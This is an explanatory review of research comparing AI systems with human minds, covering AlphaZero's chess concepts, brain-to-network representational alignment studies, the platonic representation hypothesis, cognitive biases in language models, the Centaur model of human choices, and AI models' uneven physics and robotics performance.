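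The results suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, though Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual calculation from these changes gives at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The study also had no comparison group. Seeing several odd solutions may have encouraged the players to look for odd moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. A group that studied solutions to unrelated puzzles would help separate these explanations.

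### Why its style is different

Schut and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences between AlphaZero and people. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which influence what they notice. AlphaZero learned without being taught these rules. It gives less weight to the number of pieces it has and more to space and active pieces, and it shifts play easily from one side of the board to the other.

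The training signal may also explain some differences between AlphaZero's play and human play. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, an equally strong opponent, so it looks for the best move against perfect play. A person in a drawn position may choose a confusing move, hoping that a tired opponent will make a mistake. People who are winning often simplify the position to save energy and avoid blunders. AlphaZero's loss function contains no penalty for long games, so it may choose a slow win that would exhaust a grandmaster. These explanations are conjectures, but they fit the broader idea that systems solving the same problem develop similar concepts, while their habits depend on their rewards and limits.

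Training on human examples doesn't necessarily limit a program to human ideas. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, its 37th move astonished both Lee and the commentators. Self-play can evidently take a system well beyond the examples it started with.

### Learning rules that machines discover

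AlphaZero discovered its own chess, but engineers wrote the procedure by which it learned. Other researchers have tried to automate that step too, as Clune proposed with AI-generating algorithms. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a learning rule as a program that turns a system's current settings and experience into a change in those settings. In simplified form,

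$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + f(\theta_t, D_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the settings and $D_t$ for the experience so far. Temporal-difference learning is one choice of $f$ that people invented. A machine search tries out many versions of $f$ and keeps those that produce better learners.

The best-known recent result is DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in 2025. In DiscoRL, $f$ is a neural network that sets targets for what the learner should predict and do. The network was itself trained based on how well earlier learners performed. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that the resulting rule, Disco103, can match or beat human-designed rules on Atari games, Procgen's computer-generated levels, and the survival game Crafter.

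This makes DiscoRL an even purer example of design by search than AlphaZero, because people specified neither the learner's behaviour nor the details of how it learns. They still chose the games, the rewards and the general form of the network. A high score doesn't show whether the discovered rule resembles learning in the brain. To find out, researchers would have to analyse the rule and compare it with the brain, as Schultz and colleagues compared temporal-difference learning with dopamine neurons.

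Researchers have mostly tested these rules with one learner at a time. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* compares Disco103 with a human-written rule when two learners cooperate, a setting in which each learner's progress changes what the other experiences. The difference between these settings matters when judging how closely such rules resemble human learning, which evolved among other people. There was no comparable selection for learning from companions when a rule emerged from single-agent games.

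*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* uses language models to help search for learning rules written as computer code. These models were trained on textbooks and programs by human researchers, so the search may well favour ideas that resemble theirs. Human ideas could therefore reach a learner through the rule it uses, even if the learner is never trained on human text.

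### Learning from experience outside games

Two new companies want to extend this kind of learning to general intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded one of them, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company is worth $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Oh is one of its cofounders. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as "anti-LLM" and its planned systems as "superlearners" that rely on reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.

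Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its model of the world. For the same reason, they consider training on artificial data "a big mistake". Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks that existing ideas can stop neural networks from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones.

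Extending training without human examples from games to the real world is still an ambition, and a large step. Chess has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can play millions of games without breaking anything, while a household robot has none of these. The robot's builders would also have to decide what to reward, and if they rewarded it for pleasing its owners, its training would again depend on human feedback.

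Other systems that seem to learn without human examples start from a language model already trained on enormous amounts of human text, whereas AlphaZero started from a network with random weights. One is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after training it to reason by rewarding correct answers, without showing it worked solutions. Another is Absolute Zero, introduced later that year, in which a model sets itself programming problems and a computer checks the answers.

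Any human concepts in R1-Zero or Absolute Zero could therefore have come from that text, so neither system can test convergence as AlphaZero does. They are more useful for studying how rewards change a model that has already learned from people. For example, DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. It added readable worked examples before the main reward training for the next version, R1.

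## Experiments comparing what networks and brains represent

McGrath and colleagues could look for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero only because people had already put those concepts into words. Researchers can compare sight and language more directly by showing the same pictures or sentences to people and to a network, recording the activity inside both, and measuring how well the two match. These experiments test whether networks and brains represent things in similar ways, not whether they have similar motives.

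### Predicting brain activity from a network

One common method tries to predict the brain's responses from the network's activity:

1. People look at pictures or read sentences while a scanner or a set of electrodes records the response at many points in the brain.
2. The researchers give the same items to the network and record the activity of the units in one of its layers.
3. Using most of the items, they find a weighted sum of the units that best reproduces the response at each point in the brain.
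4. They use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining items, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.
5. They divide the correlation by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. There is a limit because a brain doesn't respond identically each time it meets the same sentence.

The third step usually means solving

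$$\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ holds the network's activity for each item, $Y$ holds the brain recordings, and $W$ holds the weights. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the fit less likely to pick up accidents in the data.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, ran this kind of test on 43 language models, using three sets of brain recordings. Two sets came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and one from electrodes. The volunteers read short passages, read unconnected sentences, or listened to stories lasting about five minutes. GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall, scoring close to 100% of the noise ceiling on both reading tasks and 32% on the stories.

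The correlations behind these percentages are small. The ceiling for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, so even a perfect score would account for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings ($0.32^2 \approx 0.10$). For the stories, the ceiling was 0.20, so a score of 32% means a correlation of about 0.06.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, while performance on other language tasks did not reliably correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction is fundamental to how the brain understands language. They also found that untrained networks scored well above chance, and suggested that the architecture contributes to the match.

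A re-analysis by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, weakened several of these results. Earlier studies of the passage data had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into a fitting set and a test set, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a model could score well just by identifying which sentences came from the same passage. To show this, the researchers built a set of features that encoded only which sentences were neighbours, with no information about language. On shuffled data, these features scored extremely high.

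When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring sentences together, the ranking of GPT2-xl's layers nearly reversed. The correlation between the old and new layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A high brain score is therefore weak evidence that language models and brains are similar until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, though this result doesn't prove that the two have nothing in common.

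The link between brain scores and next-word prediction is also uncertain. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that training consistently raised the brain scores of three types of language model, but a model's skill at predicting text was a poor guide to its score. The effect of training still suggests that the match depends partly on what a model has learned.

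### Comparing patterns of dissimilarity

Another method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares brains and networks without fitting weights. Researchers measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of items, do the same for the network, and compare the two lists of differences. The lists can be compared even though the brain and the network have different numbers of parts, because both have one entry per pair.

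Suppose the items are a dog, a cat and a car, and that 0 means identical responses:

| Pair | Brain | Network | Rank in brain | Rank in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation compares the sizes of the numbers. With $b$ for the brain, $n$ for the network and bars for averages, it is

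$$r = \frac{\sum (b-\bar b)(n-\bar n)}{\sqrt{\sum (b-\bar b)^2 \sum (n-\bar n)^2}} = \frac{0.233}{\sqrt{0.287 \times 0.207}} \approx 0.96.$$

The rank (Spearman) correlation compares only their order. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $m$ is the number of pairs, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5.$$

The ordinary correlation is nearly perfect because both systems put the two animals close together and the car far away. The rank correlation is only moderate because it gives a small disagreement about which animal is more like a car as much weight as the larger difference on which the systems agree. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only one could mislead readers. Real studies use far more items, and 1,000 pictures make 499,500 pairs, but the choice of measure still affects the result.

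### Object concepts

Researchers can also ask people directly which things seem alike. In the odd-one-out task, a volunteer sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. Researchers can give a program the same test by finding the two objects it represents most similarly and counting the third as its choice. In the table above, the car would be the odd one out for both the brain and the network, so they agree completely on this measure.

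The THINGS project has the largest collection of human answers. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes it as 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Random guessing would match a third of the answers. Because people often disagree, even the best possible predictor would match only about two thirds.

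*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that Du and colleagues asked AI models the same kind of question 4.7 million times. They summarized the answers with 66 dimensions, many of which people can interpret. These dimensions also matched activity in parts of the human brain that respond to things such as faces and places. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used concepts taken from LLaMA3-70B, a language model from Meta, to predict human choices about the THINGS pictures. The predictions were less accurate than the ceiling of 67.7%, but LLaMA3-70B had learned only from text.

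Vision networks can reach answers similar to people's for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, identified the properties that best explained the choices of people and of an image network. People relied more on meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool, while the network relied much more on visual properties. A single agreement score would not show this difference, because things of the same kind often look alike.

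Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained a "teacher" network to imitate human similarity judgments and used it to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people, including on broad distinctions that the originals had handled poorly, and did better on several ordinary machine-learning tests. So human-like concepts can be useful to a machine, but the original models had not fully learned them from training on pictures.

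### What networks ignore

If a network's activity predicts brain activity well, the network contains much of the information that the brain responds to, but it may also respond to differences that people ignore. Researchers can test for this with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. For example, a mix of red and green light on a screen can look identical to pure yellow light to people.

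Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested networks that process pictures or sounds. They made metamers, which are artificial stimuli adjusted to produce nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a natural stimulus, such as a photograph of a bird. If the network discarded only details that don't matter to people, people should have recognized the metamer as a bird. When the researchers matched activity at a late stage, people often couldn't recognize the metamer at all. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognize but did not remove the problem.

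*MAME*, a later study that used people's responses to guide its search for metamers, found that networks and people agreed better on high-level features than on low-level ones. Still, Feather and colleagues had found that networks with good brain scores did not reliably have recognizable metamers. A network can therefore predict brain activity fairly well and still respond the same way to two pictures that no person would confuse.

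### Better networks are not always more brain-like

If all good solutions to vision were alike, networks should become more brain-like as they become more capable. By 2021, as Schrimpf and colleagues recount, hundreds of tests had shown that networks that recognized objects more accurately also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognizing objects. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reported that this trend had reversed, with the most accurate networks becoming worse models of the region.

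More recent results vary with the networks and the brain area. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compared networks with eight sets of recordings from people and macaque monkeys, and found that the match improved with more pretraining, then levelled off. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks trained to sort pictures into as few as eight broad categories matched human and monkey brains at least as well as a network trained to sort them into 1,000. Differences in accuracy did not explain the result.

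Training may not improve a network's match to the primary visual cortex (V1) at all. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared human fMRI recordings with two image networks, one trained to classify pictures with 75% accuracy and one with random weights. The untrained network's accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories, yet it matched V1 better. Its correlation was only 0.053, so neither network matched V1 well. Still, the untrained network had learned nothing, so some of the similarity in early vision must come from the architecture, which combines information from neighbouring points much as the visual system does.

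### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks could also resemble each other because they are all approaching the same description of the world. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality. A photograph of a red bus and the words "a red bus" are both traces of the same bus, so a network that learns enough from either images or text might represent buses in the same way.

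They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. Their argument resembles Cannell's that learners become more alike as they approach the best design, but it concerns what networks represent rather than how they learn.

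To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared each item's nearest neighbours in two networks. For item $i$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ items that networks A and B represent as most similar to it. With $k = 1$, the dog and the cat in the table above each have the same nearest neighbour in both systems, and the car does not, so the average score is two thirds.

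Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented images more similarly. They then gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Language models that predicted text better also agreed better with the vision models, even though most of the vision models had been trained without text. But the highest agreement score was about 0.16, so fewer than two of every ten nearest neighbours were the same. The study left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

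Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity to detect. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which leaves more room for chance resemblances. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (1,200 for networks with 30 and 40 layers), and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so more layers make a high chance score more likely.

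Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeating the analysis many times, and counting only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overall structure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in the overall arrangement.

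Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even that, because the original test used only 1,024 pictures. In such a small collection, two networks may both match a picture of a car to a picture of a van because there is nothing closer. With a million more pictures, their matches might be sensible but different, with the vision model matching the car to one seen from the same angle and the language model matching it to a caption about the same make of car.

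With 15 million items to choose from, the score for agreement between vision and language models on an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly large collections, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model apparently share broad categories such as vehicles and animals, but arrange the members of those categories differently. Recent language models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not continue the upward trend in agreement with vision models.

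Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. The correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its similarity to a vision model was 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people, compared with 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions. They again used 1,024 pictures at a time, so the result supports the claim that the models share broad categories more than it answers the objection about fine detail.

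Theory helps explain why the likeness is partial. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for one family of training methods, networks learning from different kinds of data will reach the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data depict the same world and pair up the same states of it. Real pictures and captions do not meet this condition exactly, since a photograph shows details that an ordinary caption omits, such as the position of every leaf. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the mismatch between vision and language is a property of the data, so it will persist however large the networks become.

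This matters for de novo AI because its senses and training data may differ from ours more than photographs differ from captions. Such an AI could still share our concept of a vehicle but sort vehicles in a way we would find strange.

### Inherited or convergent?

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with fMRI recordings, and interpreted the similarities as convergent evolution. But convergence requires separate origins, and most of these networks learned from material that people made or chose. Language models learn from human writing, and image networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, some of them with labels that people supplied. Even Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence on human-like representations "even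 if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible".

The same problem affects a result that seems to favour a shared code for sight and language. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that a language model's representation of a caption matches the brain activity of people looking at the corresponding picture. But the person who wrote the caption had also looked at the picture, and had already picked out what people find important in it.

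Labels are probably not the main reason vision networks resemble the brain in how they represent images. A label from eight equally common categories carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten bits for 1,000 categories, yet the networks trained with eight categories were just as brain-like. The pictures could still reflect human preferences, so experiments that change the pictures are more useful.

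An early study, *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016), compared networks with the brains of 15 people. Even a network trained on noise could predict some of the activity in V1 and the inferior temporal cortex, but not in a region of the parietal cortex further along the visual system. Some of the similarity evidently does not depend on people choosing the training pictures, or on training with pictures of the world at all.

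Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, ran a better-controlled test with DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. They trained three copies of the same 300-million-parameter network from scratch on 10 million images each. One copy learned from ordinary photographs from sources such as Instagram and street views, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. They compared the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people, who had each seen up to 10,000 scenes, and with magnetic recordings from four others, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely.

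With training, all three networks became better at predicting brain activity, and their early and late layers came to correspond better to early and late stages of human vision. The networks trained on satellite and cell images had no training images of faces or chairs from a human point of view, so photographers' choices can't explain their likeness to the brain. Like Olshausen and Field's edge detectors, this likeness is evidence of convergence, especially in the early visual areas.

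The network trained on ordinary photographs nevertheless did significantly better on every measure, including in V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because such photographs resemble what human brains are used to seeing. The advantage could still reflect convergence, since any creature living at our scale would see chairs and trees from the side, or inheritance, since people decided where to point the camera, or both. The test may also have favoured this network, because the volunteers were looking at ordinary photographs. Researchers could separate these explanations by training another copy on pictures taken automatically, for instance by cameras on the collars of wandering dogs.

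The amount of training mattered too. Training a much larger DINOv3 network on 1.7 billion photographs raised its average correlation with the fMRI recordings from 0.03 to 0.09, with a peak of 0.45 at the best-predicted point. The network came to match early visual areas quickly and the prefrontal cortex much later. Size made less difference. Among four smaller versions trained on the same photographs, the largest had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their average correlations were 0.107 and 0.096.

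Language has no equivalent of a satellite image, because people produced all the text there is, directly or through models that learned from them. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) found that models can predict brain activity even when trained on no more language than a child might plausibly encounter, but that language still came from people. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found the match with the brain only in models trained on human language, as the inheritance explanation predicts. A real test of convergence would need machines that had developed a language among themselves while dealing with the same physical world as us.

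## Experiments comparing how language models and people behave

Two systems can represent the world in similar ways and still act differently, so their behaviour has to be compared separately. In 2012 Sotala made three suggestions that researchers can now check: an AGI "might never have the biases" that distort human reasoning, it may begin without good models of human behaviour, and it need not get bored or tired.

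Language models are the obvious systems to check for human habits, but any habit they show may come from the human writing in their training data. The absence of a habit is more informative, because the models lack it despite that training.

### Human biases and machine biases

Psychologists often detect a bias by asking the same question twice with an irrelevant change. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with seven models from four families, using 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a plain version and an altered one, which might mention an irrelevant number, for example. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times per version and setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The bias score is

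$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1},$$

where $\mu_C$ is the average answer to the plain version, $\mu_T$ is the average answer to the altered one, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually shift. If a model's average answer on a seven-point scale moves from 3 to 4.2 in that direction, the score is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2.

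| Bias | Its usual effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls their estimates towards it | The same |
| Framing | They choose differently when the same outcome sounds like a gain or a loss | The reverse |
| Loss aversion | A loss matters more to them than an equal gain | Leaned towards the reverse |
| Escalation of commitment | They put more into a failing project because of what they have already spent | Leaned towards the reverse |
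| Confirmation bias | They favour evidence for what they already believe | Leaned towards the reverse |
| Availability | They overrate how common easily remembered events are | None |

A reversed bias isn't a human bias, but it is still a bias, because the answer depends on something that should make no difference. The models may overcorrect because their training data contains so much about famous biases, but this experiment can't test that. With five questions per bias, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable.

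Knipper, Knipper and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), collecting over 2.8 million responses from 45 models across 220 decision scenarios. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with one of eight human biases, depending on the model and the kind of decision. Some of these answers probably matched a bias by chance, since the questions were multiple-choice.

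Models and people may make the same error for different reasons. *CogBias* (2026) uses "bias" only for a pattern of behaviour, because human shortcuts come from evolution and limited resources, while a model's come from statistical patterns in its training data. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), lists three sources of bias in language models. First, the human text they are trained on contains human errors. Second, people who rate a model's answers during training have their own biases, which the training can amplify. Third, the transformer architecture lets each position in a text draw only on earlier positions, which can make the order of information matter too much whatever the training data.

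The order in which options are listed can have a large effect on choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between two tasks. Several strongly favoured one position on the list, and the researchers had to correct for this before measuring any other preference. People also show order effects, but theirs don't arise from a transformer architecture.

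Sotala was partly right about biases. Language models lack or reverse some human biases, but they share anchoring and have other biases that come from their own design. A de novo system that learned without human text or raters would avoid two of the survey's three sources of bias, but it could still have biases from its architecture.

### What training for reasoning changes

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Psychologists attribute anchoring and framing effects in people to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower thinking can correct. If a model's written reasoning worked like slower thinking in people, more reasoning should reduce these biases.

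Kraishan found no sign of this. Models that reasoned had slightly larger biases than comparable models that did not, by 0.031 on a scale with a maximum of 1, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias either. Telling a model to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, though five are too few to be sure. The models reasoned fairly briefly, averaging at most about 1,600 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, and they included GPT-5.1 but none of the strongest systems of late 2026.

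For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They measured how well different language models predicted each response. "Base" models, which have only learned to predict text, did better than the versions that companies had trained further. Training to follow instructions worsened predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training to reason worsened them by 0.14.

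Training language models to follow instructions makes them slightly worse at predicting people, and this effect has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people. Overconfidence may explain part of the loss, because the training may make models too sure of a single answer when people's answers vary. It can't explain all of it, because the models' best guesses also matched people's answers less often.

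Kraishan's results are compatible with these findings, because training can move a model's answers away from human ones without making them more rational. This suggests that the human likeness de novo AI inherits from text can fade as developers reward correct answers, as Karpathy expected.

### Predicting what people will do

Sotala suggests that an AGI may begin without good models of human behaviour. AlphaZero fits this suggestion, since it learned chess without playing against a human, but language models do not, because they can predict some human choices, including irrational ones, before anyone trains them for that task.

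*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,648 people made six decisions while talking to a chatbot. They showed framing effects and a preference for keeping things as they were, and both biases were stronger in more complicated conversations. Given each person's demographic details and earlier conversation, language models predicted the decisions and reproduced both biases and the effect of complexity. Models from the GPT-4 family did better than the newer GPT-5. This fits the finding that further training makes models less human-like, though GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways.

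A language model that predicts people well in one setting may not do so in another. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the choices show how many steps ahead people think. According to *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025), nearly all advanced methods of using language models failed to reproduce the spread of human choices.

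Models also capture how people behave in general better than how any one person behaves. Binz and colleagues gave the models participants' age, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis. This changed the accuracy of the models' predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

Researchers can make a language model much better at such predictions by training it on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur this way in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and added adjustable connections equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones. They trained these on Psych-101, which records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing.

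Their measure was the negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, and $N$ is the number of choices. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56. Since $e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

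Centaur also predicted people's behavior well in some unfamiliar experiments. Its training included a game about spaceships looking for treasure on distant planets, and it still predicted choices well when the game was about magic carpets. It also did better than Llama on logical reasoning problems, although Binz and colleagues had left all such problems out of its training. In another test, it correctly predicted people's choices in economic games 64% of the time, but those of an artificial player with similar statistics only 35% of the time, so its skill seems specific to people. On the new experiments in Psych-201, Centaur predicted people better than Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations, so further training can make a model more human-like if the training rewards human-like behavior.

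### Does good prediction show a human-like process?

Centaur makes choices similar to people's because its builders trained it to, so the similarity is not evidence of convergence. Many psychologists doubt that it reaches those choices the way people do.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It could also respond in a millisecond when prompted to. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of Cathleen O'Grady's 2025 *Science* article, reports these results. Human memory limits affect how people learn and decide, so a model without them probably works differently, even in experiments where it makes the same choices.

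Other critics suspect that Centaur uses shortcuts. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested it on the four tasks that it predicted best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in which garden and press a key to plant or reject each tree. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the keys people had pressed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. When they instead replaced the instructions with one to always answer J, Centaur didn't do so and still beat the specialised models on all four.

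The instruction to answer J is a less convincing test than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do next, and the rest of the record showed someone who was not always pressing J. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the person is ignoring. Still, the results from key presses alone show that habits such as repeating or alternating answers can account for some of Centaur's success.

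Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined shortcuts more widely. They trained smaller models on Psych-101, several of which matched Centaur's accuracy, and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{full}}}.$$

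Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the score for guessing, which is about 0.69 with two options. If a model's score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48 when information is missing, then $R = 0.21/0.25 = 0.84$.

| What the model received | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| The full record | 1.00 |
| The record without the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" in place of what people saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
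| Only the earlier choices, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

A negative value means performance worse than guessing. The models did not need most of the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but they depended heavily on what the participants saw and what happened after each choice. This largely rebuts the criticism that such models only continue a pattern of key presses, at least for Oh and Gobet's smaller models.

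A model can use the same information as people but process it differently. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a test based only on outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people choose. Oh and Gobet accept this point about their own models. They use them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their theories fall short.

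Centaur's process could still be like ours despite these objections, but they do show that matching people's choices is weak evidence either way. Comparing failures, as in the digit test, is more informative, because a model and a person that both start to fail at the seventh digit may share a limit, while a model and a person that both choose correctly may have little in common.

### Uneven abilities

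In people, a talent for physics usually comes with the ability to load a dishwasher. AI systems can have one without the other.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The graders initially marked several more answers wrong, but then checked and found that the errors were in the human solutions.

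Controlling a robot is harder for language models. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in every attempt at playing tunes on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto carts from a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack.

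Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 49 out of 50 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 out of 100 understates the contrast, because the scores come from different versions. A test of GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot allows a fairer comparison. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 19.6% of attempts at 16 tasks, though it had solved 98% of the physics problems.

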